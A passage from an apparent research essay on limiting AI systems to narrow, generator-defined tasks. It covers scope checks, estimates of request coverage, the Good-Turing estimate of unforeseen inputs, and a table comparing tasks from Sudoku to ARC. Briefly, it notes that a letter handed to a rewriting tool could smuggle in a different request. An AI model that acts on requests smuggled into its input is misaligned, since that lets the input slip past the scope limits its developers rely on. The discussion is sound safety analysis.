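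The developers had trouble controlling what the models produced and defining good synthetic data. Most checked the data by hand, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". If developers can't say precisely which examples belong in the data, they can't write an exact check for it.

A task can have a fixed instruction and still accept any text as input. A developer could offer a single button labelled "make this letter less formal", but the letter could contain anything, including a request for something else. A specialist that has only learned to rewrite letters may ignore such a request, but the scope check can't guarantee that it will.

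Coding has the same difficulty, since a parser checks only a program's form. Narrow coding tasks, such as renaming a variable or converting a file from one fixed format to another, fit better because their inputs are formal and software can check the answers. Ordinary tools already do many of these jobs.

### Bounded tasks and unforeseen inputs

The cases so far don't show how much useful work a set of narrow generators could cover. Olympiad committees look for unfamiliar problems, and ARC's designers deliberately made every task different, whereas ordinary work is probably more repetitive.

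One argument for bounded tasks is that organisations already divide their work into them. An insurer handles claims on standard forms, a bank's chatbot may need to recognise fifteen kinds of request, and a website sends its database only a few kinds of query. Someone has already listed the fields on each form and their permitted values, which is much of the work of writing a generator. Using many narrow generators together weakens a check only slightly, at least when measured in bits. Developers can also close gaps as they find them, as the AlphaGeometry team did when it raised coverage by 22 percentage points, and staff can handle the cases that remain.

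The opposing case is that much of the value is in the remainder. Ordinary software can already handle many tasks with fixed forms and known rules, so people want a model largely for work whose rules nobody has managed to write down. Somebody also has to recognise which form applies, fill it in correctly and notice when none fits. That judgement may be the most valuable part of the job, and no generator covers it when the work is divided into forms.

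#### How quickly the common requests run out

Much of this disagreement depends on how often the same kinds of request recur. Suppose there are a million kinds, ranked from most to least common, and each generator covers one kind. The table compares two assumptions about how frequency falls with rank k.

| Generators for the most common kinds | Coverage if frequency falls as 1/k | Coverage if frequency falls as 1/k² |
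|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 84% | over 99.9% |

If frequency falls as 1/k², ten generators give nearly 95 per cent coverage. If it falls as 1/k, each tenfold increase in the number of generators adds only about 16 percentage points, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 490,000 generators. By the earlier bound, combining that many weakens the check by at most 19 bits, so the main drawback is the work of writing them.

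A developer can estimate the unforeseen share from a log of real requests. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing:

share of future requests of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (requests in the log).

If a log of 10,000 requests contains 800 kinds that appear only once, about 8 per cent of the next requests will be of a kind not in the log. This estimate assumes that people's needs don't change. If the share is much higher a few months later, the task has failed the stability test.

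Two requests should count as the same kind only if one narrow generator could cover both. A generator that covered everything labeled "writing" or "coding" would hardly be narrower than a general language model, so these broad labels make requests look more repetitive than they are.

Coverage also treats every request as equally valuable. Suppose generators cover 95 per cent of requests, and each of the others is worth 20 times as much as a covered one. The covered share of the value is

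0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 20) = 49 per cent.

Both sides could then be right, since most requests would be routine while most of the value came from the exceptions.

#### Competition from general models

A general model can also learn a bounded task from a small fraction of its training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09 per cent of a general language model's training data with iGSM problems. The model became significantly better at these problems, and slightly better at ones longer than any it had trained on. Together with InternGeometry's results, this suggests that developers who choose a narrow generator will often have to justify it on safety rather than performance.

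Sending requests that fail the scope check to a general model would restore full coverage, but the system would then exclude only what that model refuses. To keep the narrower scope, the developer has to refuse those requests or pass them to a person.

### The tasks compared

In the table, M marks a figure that comes from a published result or follows from the task's definition, and J marks a judgement.

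| Task | Generator class | Coverage | Likely exclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Completed grids with digits removed | Nearly all published puzzles (J) | At least 115 bits on random grids (M) | An ordinary solver already does the job |
| Go | Rules of the game | All legal positions (M) | 98.8% of random boards (M) | Errors on rare legal positions |
| Olympiad geometry, AlphaGeometry | Formal language with nine kinds of statement | 66%, translated by hand (M) | Nearly all other olympiad problems (J) | Problems the language can't state |
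| Olympiad geometry, AlphaGeometry2 | Extended formal language | 88% by hand, 66% translated automatically (M) | Nearly all other olympiad problems (J) | Translation from English |
| School mathematics, iGSM | Fixed sentences about random dependencies | Close to 0% of GSM8K (J) | Nearly all other text (J) | Natural wording and common sense |
| School mathematics, GSM-Symbolic | 100 templates | About 1.2% of GSM8K (M) | Nearly all other text (J) | New wording needs a new template |
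| School mathematics, TinyGSM | General language model | Nearly all (J) | Close to 0% (J) | Vacuous check |
| ARC, known tasks | 400 fixed Python programs | About 97% of tasks (M) | Nearly all other puzzles (J) | Someone must solve each task first |
| ARC, new tasks | Arbitrary Python programs | All (M) | 0% (M) | Vacuous check |
| Injury photographs | Learned image generators | Uncertain (J) | Low (J) | No formal description of a photograph |
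| Writing, coding and assistance | General language model | Nearly all (J) | Close to 0% (J) | No formal definition of the task |
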